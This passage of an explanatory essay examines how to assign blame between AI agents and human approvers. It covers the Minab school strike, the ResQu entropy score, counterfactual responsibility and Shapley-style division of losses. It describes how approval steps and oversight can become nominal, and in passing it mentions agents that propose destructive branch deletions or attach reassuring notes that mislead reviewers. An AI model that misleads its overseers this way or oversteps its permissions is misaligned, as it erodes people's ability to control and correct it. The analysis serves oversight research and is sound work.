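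The rule therefore works best for deciding which incidents to investigate. A separate reviewer can then judge whether the agent's proposal was bad, and the company can publish both the number of incidents investigated and the number of proposals judged bad. If the first number stays level while the second falls, either the agents have improved or the reviewers have become more lenient. A second group of reviewers can check which explanation is right.

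### A contested case: the school in Minab

Sometimes the facts a reviewer would need aren't public. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

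Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

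These statements could all be true. Software can process an outdated record exactly as designed and still present a school as a military target, and a human can then make the final decision without seeing how old the record is. Palantir's statement concerns whether the software malfunctioned, and Amodei's concerns who had the authority to decide. Neither settles whether the person who decided could realistically have noticed the mistake.

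The pace of the strikes doesn't show who was to blame either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one about every 86 seconds, but officers may still have had time for careful review, because many teams may have worked at once and some targets may have been reviewed long before the war. To assign blame for this error, an investigator would need to know what the system proposed, how it displayed the age of the intelligence, how long the reviewers had, and whether the warnings reached them.

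Until the Pentagon releases that information, the accurate entry for the Minab strike is "unresolved". A form that offers only "human error" and "system error" would make the reviewer guess, and the bank-loan experiments suggest that people who guess tend to blame the human. Leaving such cases out would also distort the record, because organisations could keep their worst errors out of it by withholding information.

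### Should one person answer for each agent?

Many organisations want to name a person responsible for each agent before anything goes wrong. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 29 experts whether governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles reports that 21 of them (72%) agreed or strongly agreed. Five disagreed and three were neutral.

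In their article on the results, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe recommend naming an accountable human for every decision. They argue that regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible and won't accept "the AI agent" as an answer. Several panellists worried that calling agents autonomous lets companies escape blame. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore described the outcome as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged."

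The experts were judging a statement about treating agents as decision makers, so the 72% figure doesn't show support for a single named owner. Someone can reject treating agents that way and still want several people or a whole company to be responsible. Some of the experts also thought the statement went too far. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University said that treating agents as autonomous doesn't necessarily make governance fail, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it might be fine when the stakes are low.

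Research into presenting AI to staff as an employee gives some support to naming one person as the owner. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports that one participant described colleagues who blamed errors on "Kevin", their AI system. Managers who reviewed documents from an "AI employee" were 44% more likely to pass the work on for further review than to check it themselves. A named owner would have a reason to check the work even if everyone expected the next person to do it.

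When no one is named as responsible, organisations also disagree about whom to blame. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) found that studies give a wide range of answers, including the technology chief, the vendor and the board. Two companies with identical agents could have very different records simply because one blames its vendor and the other its staff.

SmarterArticles objects that a company can name one person on a form far more easily than it can share responsibility among everyone who built, bought and configured the system. The person named may be an employee who didn't design the agent, can't fully inspect it and has little power to stop it. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the law still has important gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. If an injured customer has trouble suing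 the developer, the named employee and their company become easier targets, whatever their part in the error.

The panel's article partly addresses this by also recommending governance of the whole system, including the developer and the company that deploys the agent, so that responsibility remains shared. The two recommendations are compatible if the named person's job is to answer questions and get problems fixed, and that person isn't automatically blamed for the error. They conflict if a company stops investigating once it has identified the named person.

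Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, wants companies to establish who owns each AI application, but calls it "accountability theater" when a reviewer lacks the time, training or authority to challenge the AI. The same conditions could determine how a reviewer's misses are recorded. A miss caused by too little time or authority would be attributed to whoever set the workload or withheld the authority, just as one caused by a poorly designed screen is attributed to the company that designed it.

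By that standard, it is most useful to name the person who can change the agent's permissions or switch it off. In many companies that is a manager, who also sets the limits for the person who clicks "approve" 400 times a day. Naming both and noting what each could change adds one line to the form.

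## Measuring how much the approver's decision adds

Someone who clicks "approve" 400 times a day may be deciding a lot or almost nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a human in the loop as a person whose contribution the process needs in order to produce a decision. Even an approver who says yes to everything fits that definition, because the agent waits until they answer.

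Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model measures how well an outsider could predict the final action from the machine's output alone. If the outsider could predict it every time, the person's decision is necessary but adds nothing.

### How the score works

The model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 97% of the time has 0.19 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy is

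*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Let *Z* be the final action and *Y* the machine's output. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows only how often each action happens. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty left for someone who has also seen the machine's output. The person's share is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The score is 0 when the machine's output completely determines the action and 1 when knowing the output doesn't help predict the action.

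Suppose a program screens an agent's proposals and marks 80% of them "go" and 20% "stop". A person sees each mark and makes the final decision. They allow 97% of the proposals marked "go" and overrule 10% of the "stop" marks, so 79.6% of all proposals run, and *H*(*Z*) is 0.730 bits. After a "go" mark, there is a 3% chance that the person will refuse, which leaves 0.194 bits of uncertainty. After a "stop" mark, there is a 10% chance that they will allow the action, which leaves 0.469 bits. Weighting these by how often each mark occurs gives

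*H*(*Z*|*Y*) = 0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.469 = 0.249 bits,

and the score is 0.249 / 0.730, or about 0.34. It falls as the person defers more.

| "Go" proposals allowed | "Stop" marks overruled | All marks overruled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 40% | 20% | 0.86 |
| 97% | 10% | 4.4% | 0.34 |
| 99% | 3% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The person in the example disagrees with the program in fewer than one case in twenty but still scores 0.34. The score is therefore not a share of decisions, and blaming this person for 34% of the errors would be a mistake.

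Someone who reversed every mark would score 0, just like someone who followed every mark, because the marks would predict every action in both cases. Nobody is likely to reverse them all, but the possibility is a good reason to report the share of marks overruled next to the score.

### Why the share is often low

Douer and Meyer demonstrated the model on a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless. A person always makes the final decision and can override the system's classification. The model assumes that this person is rational, knows how accurate the system is, and has some information that the system lacks.

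The person's share depends mainly on how well each party can tell targets from harmless objects. If the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's share drops below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero, because a rational person with poor information should usually follow a system with good information. When both are equally good, the person's share is 40% to 60%. When both are equally poor, it is 60% to 80%, since the system then provides little useful information.

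An approver may be in a weaker position than this person. An approver who knows only what the agent's screen shows about a proposal has almost no independent information, so the model's assumption fails and the approver's share should be even lower.

The share rises again if the person and the system's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. With a system three times as sensitive as the person, the share is under 10% when their priorities match, but 40% to 50% when their thresholds differ more than tenfold. A person who minds false alarms far more than the designers did has good reason to overrule even an accurate system.

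The model gives the same score to a system that waits for approval and one that goes ahead unless the person cancels, provided the person would make the same decisions in both. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model ignores time. An approver with 30 seconds to cancel may not read the notice in time, in which case the two designs would produce different decisions and different scores.

### A competent operator who scores zero

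*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About one alert in 3,900 is false, and flushing the container then ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can go and look first, but this delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels.

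Operators estimated that 90% of the time they could tell unaided whether a container was empty. But false alerts are so rare that even when an operator believes the container is full, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. In that case, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing it and about 748 for checking it. The best policy is to obey every alert, and an operator who does so scores zero. The researchers say that an operator whose procedures dictate the response to each alert also scores zero.

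The researchers then asked five people at the factory about a story in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined a full container. The control-room operator thought the person in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor thought that person was fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed with him. The researchers call these answers anecdotal, but the answers fit the moral crumple zone pattern.

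But the supervisor had a reasonable objection. In the story, the shift manager had filled that container half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called him. The calculation includes only two options, flushing the container and doing a 15-minute inspection. A short call might well be worth making when an operator has doubts, and an operator who sometimes called would no longer score zero, so the zero depends partly on which options the researchers included.

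### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

The dairy's zero applies to an ideal operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares real people with that ideal. In two experiments, 90 students acted as factory inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle whose height gave an uncertain clue about whether an item was defective, and a red or green light from an alert system. The researchers controlled how informative the heights and lights were, so they could calculate a perfectly rational inspector's score. They compared that score with the score from the students' actual decisions and with the students' ratings of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

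| Experiment | Student's own clue | Alert system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (60 students) | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second (30 students) | Weak | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| | Weak | Strong but very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

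The strong system flagged 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones, and the weak system flagged 69% and 31%. The very cautious system flagged nearly every defective item but also 65% of the intact ones, so students had to rely more on their own judgement.

Across the six rows, the predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, so the model is good at predicting which situations will give people more influence. It is much worse at predicting how much influence they will take. For example, students with a weak clue and a strong system had a share of 46% or 43%, when the model predicted 12%.

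That extra influence made their decisions worse. In the first experiment, these students would have been more accurate if they had ignored the rectangle and followed the alert system's lights. This is the reverse of automation bias, and Douer and Meyer attribute it to the students overestimating their own ability. But 40% of the items were defective and the students learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they had far more reason to stay involved than someone approving an agent's mostly sound proposals.

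The students' sense of their own contribution correlated closely with the measured share (0.94). That sense seems to have come mostly from how good they thought the system was, and less from their actual contribution. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a separate study of human oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

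People who only watch are less sensitive to the difference between a weak and a strong system. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the task with 30 pairs of students, one deciding and the other watching. All of them had a weak clue. The decider's measured share was 81% with the weak system and 49% with the strong one. Deciders rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one, while observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. A manager who watches an approver at work may therefore notice that a better agent reduces the approver's influence, but underestimate the reduction.

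### Applying the score to an agent's proposals

The alert systems in these experiments had two possible outputs, but an agent at an approval step has only one, because every entry in the log is a proposal. If *Y* is always "proposed", knowing it can't reduce uncertainty about *Z*, so *H*(*Z*|*Y*) equals *H*(*Z*) and the score is 1. An approver who refuses one proposal in 10,000 would therefore appear to have complete control. If the approver never refuses, both entropies are zero and the score is undefined.

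To get a useful score, an operator has to record something about the content of each proposal, but the result can be almost anything depending on what they record. Suppose an approver refuses 30 of 1,000 proposals, and all 30 are among the 100 that would delete something.

| What the operator records as *Y* | Score |
|---|---|
| That the agent made a proposal | 1 |
| Whether the proposal was a deletion | 0.45 |
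| The full text, if no two proposals are the same | 0 |

The approver did not change between the rows. The last score is zero because each text occurs only once, with one decision, so the text trivially predicts the decision.

Recording whether each proposal was sound doesn't solve the problem either, because a perfect approver would still score the same as one with no influence. In Yan's study, the group that decided on every action let about 40% of the overreaching ones through and scores 0.69. If they had approved every required action and refused every overreaching one, they would have scored 0, because the type of action would then have predicted every decision.

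This is because the model counts only what can't be predicted from the machine's output as a human contribution. Suppose one approver refuses every command that deletes a remote branch, and another refuses a particular deletion because they know a colleague still needs the branch. If *Y* records whether a command deletes a remote branch, only the second approver contributes anything under the model, though both may have saved someone's work.

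The best choice for *Y* is probably the decision a machine would have made without the approver. A company could run an automated checker in the background, record whether it would allow or block each proposal, and compare its verdicts with the approver's decisions. If the score is zero and the approver agreed every time, the checker could have replaced the approver without changing any of these actions. If the company would otherwise let the agent act with no check at all, it doesn't need entropy, because the refusal rate already measures how often the approver changes what happens.

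### Influence and good judgement

Even with a sensible choice of *Y*, a high score can come from bad decisions. An approver who tossed a coin for every proposal would score 1. In the worked example, the score would still be 0.34 if the person had overruled the same number of each kind of mark but chosen them at random. Douer and Meyer's model assumes no random noise inside the system, so it attributes all the unpredictability to the person, including any caused by boredom or by slips such as clicking the wrong button.

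The score also assumes that people behave consistently. Suppose an approver overrules 20% of marks in the morning, as in the first row of the earlier table, and accepts every mark in the afternoon. Their score is 0.86 for the morning and 0 for the afternoon. Pooling equal numbers of decisions from both periods gives 0.59, which would hide that nobody was checking for half the day. Douer and Meyer recommend calculating the score separately for periods when behaviour is stable. An operator could split the log by time of day or by how many prompts the approver had already answered.

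The score is an average, so it can't show how much the approver contributed to a particular error. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The second compares the expected value of the person's action with that of the best available option.

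In their example, a system warns of a problem, and its evidence alone gives a 72% chance that the problem is real. The person's own observation suggests a chance of only 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, so the person ignores the warning, but the problem turns out to be real. By this measure, the person supplied 79% of the information, and their decision gets the top score for reasonableness even though it led to a loss.

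Separating these two questions is useful because a person can have a lot of influence over a bad outcome without having decided badly. The reasonableness measure has a weakness, though. It uses exponentials of the expected costs and benefits, so the result depends on the units. Douer and Meyer give a case where the slightly worse of two options scores 78%. Multiplying all the values by ten, as in a switch from centimetres to millimetres, would reduce that score to under 10%. Both measures also need probabilities that an investigator will rarely have for a single command. Other methods for single events start from what would have happened if one party had acted differently.

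The average score is better suited to testing a company's claim that a person controls its agent. Hsu and colleagues suggest collecting decision times, edit rates, refusal rates and samples of review quality as evidence about whether approval works. A ResQu score against a background checker would add a direct estimate of whether the person's decisions differ from what a machine would have done.

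If an approver overrules the checker in only three cases per thousand and scores 0.04, the company can't credibly claim that this person decides what the agent does. It should still examine those three cases before removing the approval step, because stopping one disastrous action could justify checking all the others.

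## Dividing blame by what would have happened otherwise

People usually decide whether an action caused an outcome by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes this "but-for" test as the standard approach. In the branch deletion, the branches would still exist if either the agent or the user had acted differently. The test therefore counts both of their actions as causes and can't divide the blame between them.

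Chockler and Halpern (2004) offer a graded version in *Responsibility and Blame*. A party scores 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's act became decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote for the winner became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each of those six voters scores 1.

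With one agent and one approver, both are decisive, so both score 1. The scores aren't shares, so they don't have to add up to 1. They can differ when there are several approvers. Suppose a command can run with a yes from either of two managers, and both say yes. Neither could have stopped it alone, so each scores 1/2, while the agent still scores 1. If the command needs a yes from both managers, either could have stopped it, and everyone scores 1. A manager who clicks yes without reading therefore scores 1/2 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

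The score also depends on how an investigator models the case. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the simple but-for test. On the graded version, she scores 1/2 if the model includes only who threw, and can score 1 if it also includes whose rock hit. Similarly, if a cleanup script would have deleted the same branches an hour after the agent did, the agent could score 1/2 or 1 depending on how much detail the investigator includes.

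None of this depends on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a party could have expected to bear given what it knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullet, each has a blame of 1/10.

A lone approver can stop any bad proposal, so their blame for approving a proposal is the probability, given what they knew, that it was bad. If 2% of similar prompts are bad, their blame is 0.02. Chockler and Halpern add that what a person should have known may matter more, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without checking for high blood pressure, which makes the drug dangerous. If reading the command would have raised the probability to 50%, an approver who didn't read it has a blame of 0.5 by that standard.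 If the screen never showed the command, their blame stays at 0.02, so the measure formally separates careless misses from those caused by the screen.

Credit for preventing harm raises a similar problem when one party reacts to another. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin who poisons the coffee only because the antidote is there. A widely used extension of the but-for test counts the antidote as a cause of the person's survival because it considers what would happen if the antidote were removed and the poison stayed, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

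Similarly, a company may let its agent attempt risky commands only because a person checks them. Each error the approver catches then looks like a prevented harm, but without an approver the company wouldn't have allowed the attempt. In simulated card games, Triantafyllou and colleagues adjusted the definition of a cause to handle such dependencies. The largest total change this made to the players' responsibility scores ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method.

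### How many errors the advice caused

The same question can produce shares when we ask it about many errors at once. Suppose a company shows reviewers a set of bad commands. Reviewers who see only the command approve 15% of them. Reviewers who also see a note from the agent saying that the command is safe approve 50%. Without the note, 15 errors in every 100 decisions would have got through instead of 50, so the share of errors due to the note is

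1 − 15/50 = 70%.

Epidemiologists call this calculation the attributable fraction and use it to estimate how much of a disease among exposed people came from the exposure. In *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025) distinguish it from the probability of necessity, the chance that an error made after bad advice wouldn't have happened without that advice. According to *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), the two are equal only under two assumptions.

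One assumption is that the groups differ only in the advice. A company can ensure this by randomly choosing who sees the advice, but it can't assume it in ordinary logs, where the agent may write more reassurance for commands that are harder to judge.

The other assumption, monotonicity, is that the note never leads a reviewer to refuse a bad command they would otherwise have approved. This could easily be false, because an absurd note might make a careless reviewer look again. If it is false, the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. It would be 100% if the note alerted all 15 reviewers who would have approved the command without it, and misled 50 others who would have refused. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) explains that data can sometimes disprove monotonicity but usually can't confirm it.

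The study by Chanda and colleagues largely avoided this problem because its physicians answered each question before and after seeing the system's advice. In cases where the advice was wrong, the number of wrong answers rose from 44 before the advice to 61 after it, so the formula gives 1 − 44/61, or 28%. Counting the 17 answers that changed from right to wrong gives the same result, since wrong advice never led anyone to correct a mistake. An ordinary approval prompt can't provide this evidence because the person sees the proposal before forming a view.

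Advice can reduce errors overall and still cause most of the errors that remain. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example, restated here in terms of approvals. For half of the bad commands, the agent's note raises the approval rate from 10% to 40%. For the other half, it lowers the rate from 80% to 10%, perhaps because it mentions the detail that reveals the problem. The overall error rate falls from 45% to 25%, so the note is worth having. But it raised the error rate by 30 points for half of the commands, or 15 points overall. It therefore caused at least 15 of the 25 points that remain, or 60%. Someone who looked only at the overall rates would conclude that the note had caused no errors.

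These calculations assume that each reviewer definitely would or definitely wouldn't have approved the command without the note. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider decisions that are partly random. If no hidden factor makes some reviewers or commands more error-prone than others, a reviewer without the note would make a fresh decision with a 15% chance of error, so 85% of the errors wouldn't have happened without the note.

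The same two error rates are compatible with both 70% and 85%, so more of the same data wouldn't show which is right. Reviewers and commands differ in ways that a log doesn't record, so the 85% probably doesn't hold exactly. It seems best to report the 70% as a minimum, provided the company assigned the note at random.

No version of the calculation can identify which particular errors the note caused, because the company sees each reviewer's decision with the note or without it, but never both. Courts face this problem too. Zhang and colleagues cite litigation over silicone breast implants in which a US court required evidence that the implants had at least doubled the risk of disease, which would make them more likely than not to have caused a given case.

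If a company applied this cutoff to each approved error, it would blame the note for all 50, because the note more than tripled the error rate. But about 15 of those errors would have happened anyway. If the note raised the rate only from 15% to 25%, the company would blame the note for none of the errors, even though it caused about 40% of them. A company that needs totals should therefore record that the note caused about 35 of the 50 errors, without saying which ones.

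In a single case, an operator can test what the agent would have done otherwise more easily than what the approver would have done. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes tools that replace one step in an agent's run, continue from there, and check whether the failure disappears. An operator could use such a tool to see whether the agent would still have proposed deleting remote branches if it had first checked who was using them. But agents' choices are partly random, so the operator would need several runs, and the result would again be a rate. The operator can't rerun the approver's decision in the same way, because the approver would remember making it the first time.

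### Dividing a loss between the agent and the approver

Some organisations need shares of blame that add up to 100%, for instance to split the cost of errors between an agent's supplier and the company that employs the approvers. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the best-known way to calculate them.

Suppose an agent's proposals are bad 5% of the time and the approver misses 40% of the bad ones, so 2% of all proposals cause harm. To divide the blame, we need a standard to compare each party against. A good agent might make bad proposals 1% of the time, and a good approver might miss 10% of them. If both met these standards, only 0.1% of proposals would cause harm, which leaves 1.9 percentage points to divide between them.

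How much each party's improvement saves depends on who improves first. The Shapley value averages over both orders.

| Who improves first | Saved by improving the agent | Saved by improving the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.6 points (2.0% to 0.4%) | 0.3 points (0.4% to 0.1%) |
| Approver | 0.4 points (0.5% to 0.1%) | 1.5 points (2.0% to 0.5%) |
| Average | 1.0 point | 0.9 points |

Let *b* and *m* be the actual rates of bad proposals and misses, and *b*₀ and *m*₀ the standards. For two parties, the averages simplify to

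agent's share = (*b* − *b*₀)(*m* + *m*₀)/2

approver's share = (*m* − *m*₀)(*b* + *b*₀)/2.

These formulas assume that the approver's miss rate stays the same when the agent improves. If a better agent made the approver less attentive and the miss rate rose to 60%, improving the agent first would save 1.4 points instead of 1.6.

Even with perfect measurements, the result depends heavily on the standards. The next table varies only the miss rate the company expects of a good approver.

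| Miss rate expected of a good approver | Points to divide | Agent's share | Approver's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

This approver is responsible for 60% of the excess harm when compared with a perfect approver, but only about 18% when compared with one who misses 30% of bad proposals. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of bad proposals from a short description. If that were the standard, the approver would be doing better than expected and would get a credit of 0.45 points. If the company expected perfection from both the agent and the approver, each would be responsible for half of the harm, so an even split is the Shapley value when both are held to an impossible standard.

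A supplier and its customer can't settle their dispute by agreeing to use the Shapley value alone, because they will still disagree about the standards. The supplier will want a strict standard for approvers, and the customer will want a lenient one. An experiment could help by measuring how many bad proposals competent people miss with the same screen and workload as the approver.

Another option is to compare each party with the best it could have done. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) illustrates this with two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction, don't brake, and crash. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second a 60% chance. A crash happens only if neither car stops, so there would have been a 12% chance of a crash even if both had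 braked.

The Shapley value gives the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24. The total is 0.88 because nobody could have removed the remaining 0.12. Both cars did the same thing, but the first gets more than twice as much responsibility because its braking would have been more likely to work.

The formulas above give the same numbers if the standard is each car's failure rate when braking and its actual failure rate is 100%. An approver who approves everything without reading is like a car that doesn't brake. Such an approver gets a smaller share of the blame with a poor screen, where even a careful reader would miss 60% of bad proposals, than with a good one. This seems fair, since reading the good screen would have prevented more failures. But it also means that when a company improves its screens, inattentive approvers get a larger share of the blame for the same behaviour.

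The Shapley value also fails the earlier test that a measure of the agent should stay the same when only the approver changes. If the approver's miss rate rises from 40% to 80%, the agent's share rises from 1.0 to 1.8 points, even though the agent still makes bad proposals 5% of the time. So although it can be used to divide a bill, it shouldn't be recorded as the agent's reliability.

### Other ways to share the loss

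Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic compared the Shapley value with four alternatives in an earlier paper, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021). They studied teams whose members make a series of decisions, and assigned each member a share of the gap between the team's average result and the best it could have achieved. The table applies their five methods to the agent and approver above, using the 1% and 10% standards instead of the best possible result.

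| Method | How it works | Agent | Approver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Average what each party's improvement saves over every order of improvement | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Banzhaf index | Average what each party's improvement saves over every combination of the others improving or not | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Marginal contribution | Count what each party could have saved by itself, with the others unchanged | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
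| Max-efficient rationality | Assign as much blame as possible, but never give a party or group more than it could have saved | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.3 to 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average participation | For each party or group, split what it could have saved equally among the members who matter, then average | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.67 |

The researchers invented average participation. Max-efficient rationality gives a range here because many splits of blame satisfy its conditions, so a company would need another rule to choose one.

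A method is called valid if the total blame never exceeds the loss. Marginal contribution fails this test because improving either party would have prevented many of the same harms, and it counts those harms twice. The Banzhaf index equals the Shapley value for two parties, but with more than two it can also assign too much blame. A method is called efficient if the total blame always equals the loss. Of the three, only the Shapley value guarantees this, so it is the natural choice when the whole loss must be divided among the parties.

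Performance monotonicity means that a party's blame never rises because it performed better while everyone else stayed the same. The Shapley value doesn't guarantee this, as Triantafyllou and colleagues prove with a small game in which two players each choose 0, 1 or 2. If both choose 0, the team earns nothing. If both choose 2, or one chooses 2 and the other 0, the team earns 2. Every other combination earns 0.9.

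At first, both players choose 0 and the team earns 0. Either player could have raised the team's earnings to the full 2 by choosing 2, so they share the loss equally and each gets a blame of 1. Then the first player switches to 1, which raises the team's earnings to 0.9 and leaves a loss of 1.1. The second player can't reduce this loss, because the team now earns 0.9 whatever they choose. The first player therefore gets all 1.1 of the blame, more than before, even though their switch improved the result.

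Something similar could happen between an agent and an approver. Suppose an agent at first writes obviously broken commands that the approver could easily replace with good ones. An update then makes the commands mediocre but hard to improve. The update reduces the harm, but the approver can no longer prevent what remains, so the agent's share of the blame may grow. That share would therefore be a poor measure of whether the update helped.

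Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee both efficiency (the total blame matches the loss) and performance monotonicity (better performance never increases blame) if it also gives equal blame to parties who contribute equally and none to parties who couldn't have made a difference. Those last two fairness conditions are hard to abandon, so a company has to decide whether it cares more about efficiency or performance monotonicity.

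One of their simulations resembles an approval step. One program steers a character through a grid where some squares carry penalties, and a second program, the overseer, can override its moves for a small penalty. The overseer plans its interventions using an estimate of how reliable the first program is. Under marginal contribution and average participation, the overseer's blame was lowest when that estimate was correct. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, an overseer that misjudged the first program could get less blame than one that judged it correctly.

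Marginal contribution has a different weakness when preventing harm would require several parties to act together. In the example with two managers, either manager's approval was enough, so neither could have prevented the harm alone. Each therefore gets a marginal contribution of zero, even if both approved without reading. In another simulation, with four players, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame when preventing the loss required at least two players to change.

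Average participation never assigns more blame than the loss, and a party can't get more blame by performing better, as long as the same parties could still have made a difference. But it leaves part of the loss unassigned, and its figures are harder to explain to someone who has to pay a share.

All of these calculations need error rates, which a company will know only roughly. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty should never give a party more blame than it would get if everyone's behaviour were known exactly. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

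Suppose the 40% miss rate comes from an approver missing 20 of 50 planted errors. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. To avoid blaming anyone too much, a company would use the end of the range that gives each party the smallest share. Here that is 28% for both, so the approver gets 0.54 points instead of 0.9 and the agent gets 0.76 instead of 1.0, leaving about 0.6 of the original 1.9 points unassigned. In the researchers' simulations, using a single best estimate typically gave a party too much blame, while the cautious approach left more blame unassigned as uncertainty grew. They warn that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behaviour.

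Methods based on outcomes also ignore whether anyone broke a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a crash in which one driver runs a stop sign but couldn't have avoided the collision, while the other obeys the law but could probably have avoided it by speeding. Under these methods, the law-abiding driver gets more blame. Similarly, an approver who skips a required check gets no blame for skipping it if the check wouldn't have revealed the problem. A company may still want to discipline that person, because the same habit will let through errors that a check would have caught, but it will need a record of skipped checks.

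### Errors the person would have made alone

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, sort errors into types instead of calculating shares. They consider systems in which an AI makes the decision if it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a person. For each error, they ask what would have happened if a person had made the decision without the AI.

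They answer this with a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each part of the system depends on the others. The input affects the AI's output, both affect the person's judgement, and the final decision comes from either the AI or the person. To find what the person would have done alone, an investigator keeps the facts of the case the same, replaces the rule for making the final decision with one that uses only the person, and calculates the result.

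An error is inevitable if the person alone would also have made it, and avoidable if they wouldn't have.

| | AI flagged the case | AI decided by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Inevitable error** | The person is responsible | The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible |
| **Avoidable error** | Unclear | The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible |

Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, with a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. Of the 158 errors, they counted 73 as avoidable and 85 as inevitable. The AI had flagged 2 of the inevitable errors, and the stand-in doctor was responsible for only those 2.

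The 83 unflagged but inevitable errors don't fit a purely causal account, because asking the doctor wouldn't have changed the result. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designers responsible, because they argue that a trustworthy AI should always consider whether a person could help. That duty is reasonable, but it means they rely on the duty, rather than the causal model, to assign responsibility for more than half of the errors in their example.

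Blame is unclear when the AI flags a case and the person gets it wrong but would have got it right alone. Their formal definitions assign every avoidable error to the AI and the designers because asking for help would have prevented it, but here the AI did ask. They seem to allow for this in their conclusion, where they divide avoidable errors into flagged and unflagged ones and say that the person may be responsible if the AI requested intervention. The X-ray test couldn't settle the question because the stand-in doctor was an image classifier, which presumably gave the same answer whatever the AI had said and so couldn't be misled.

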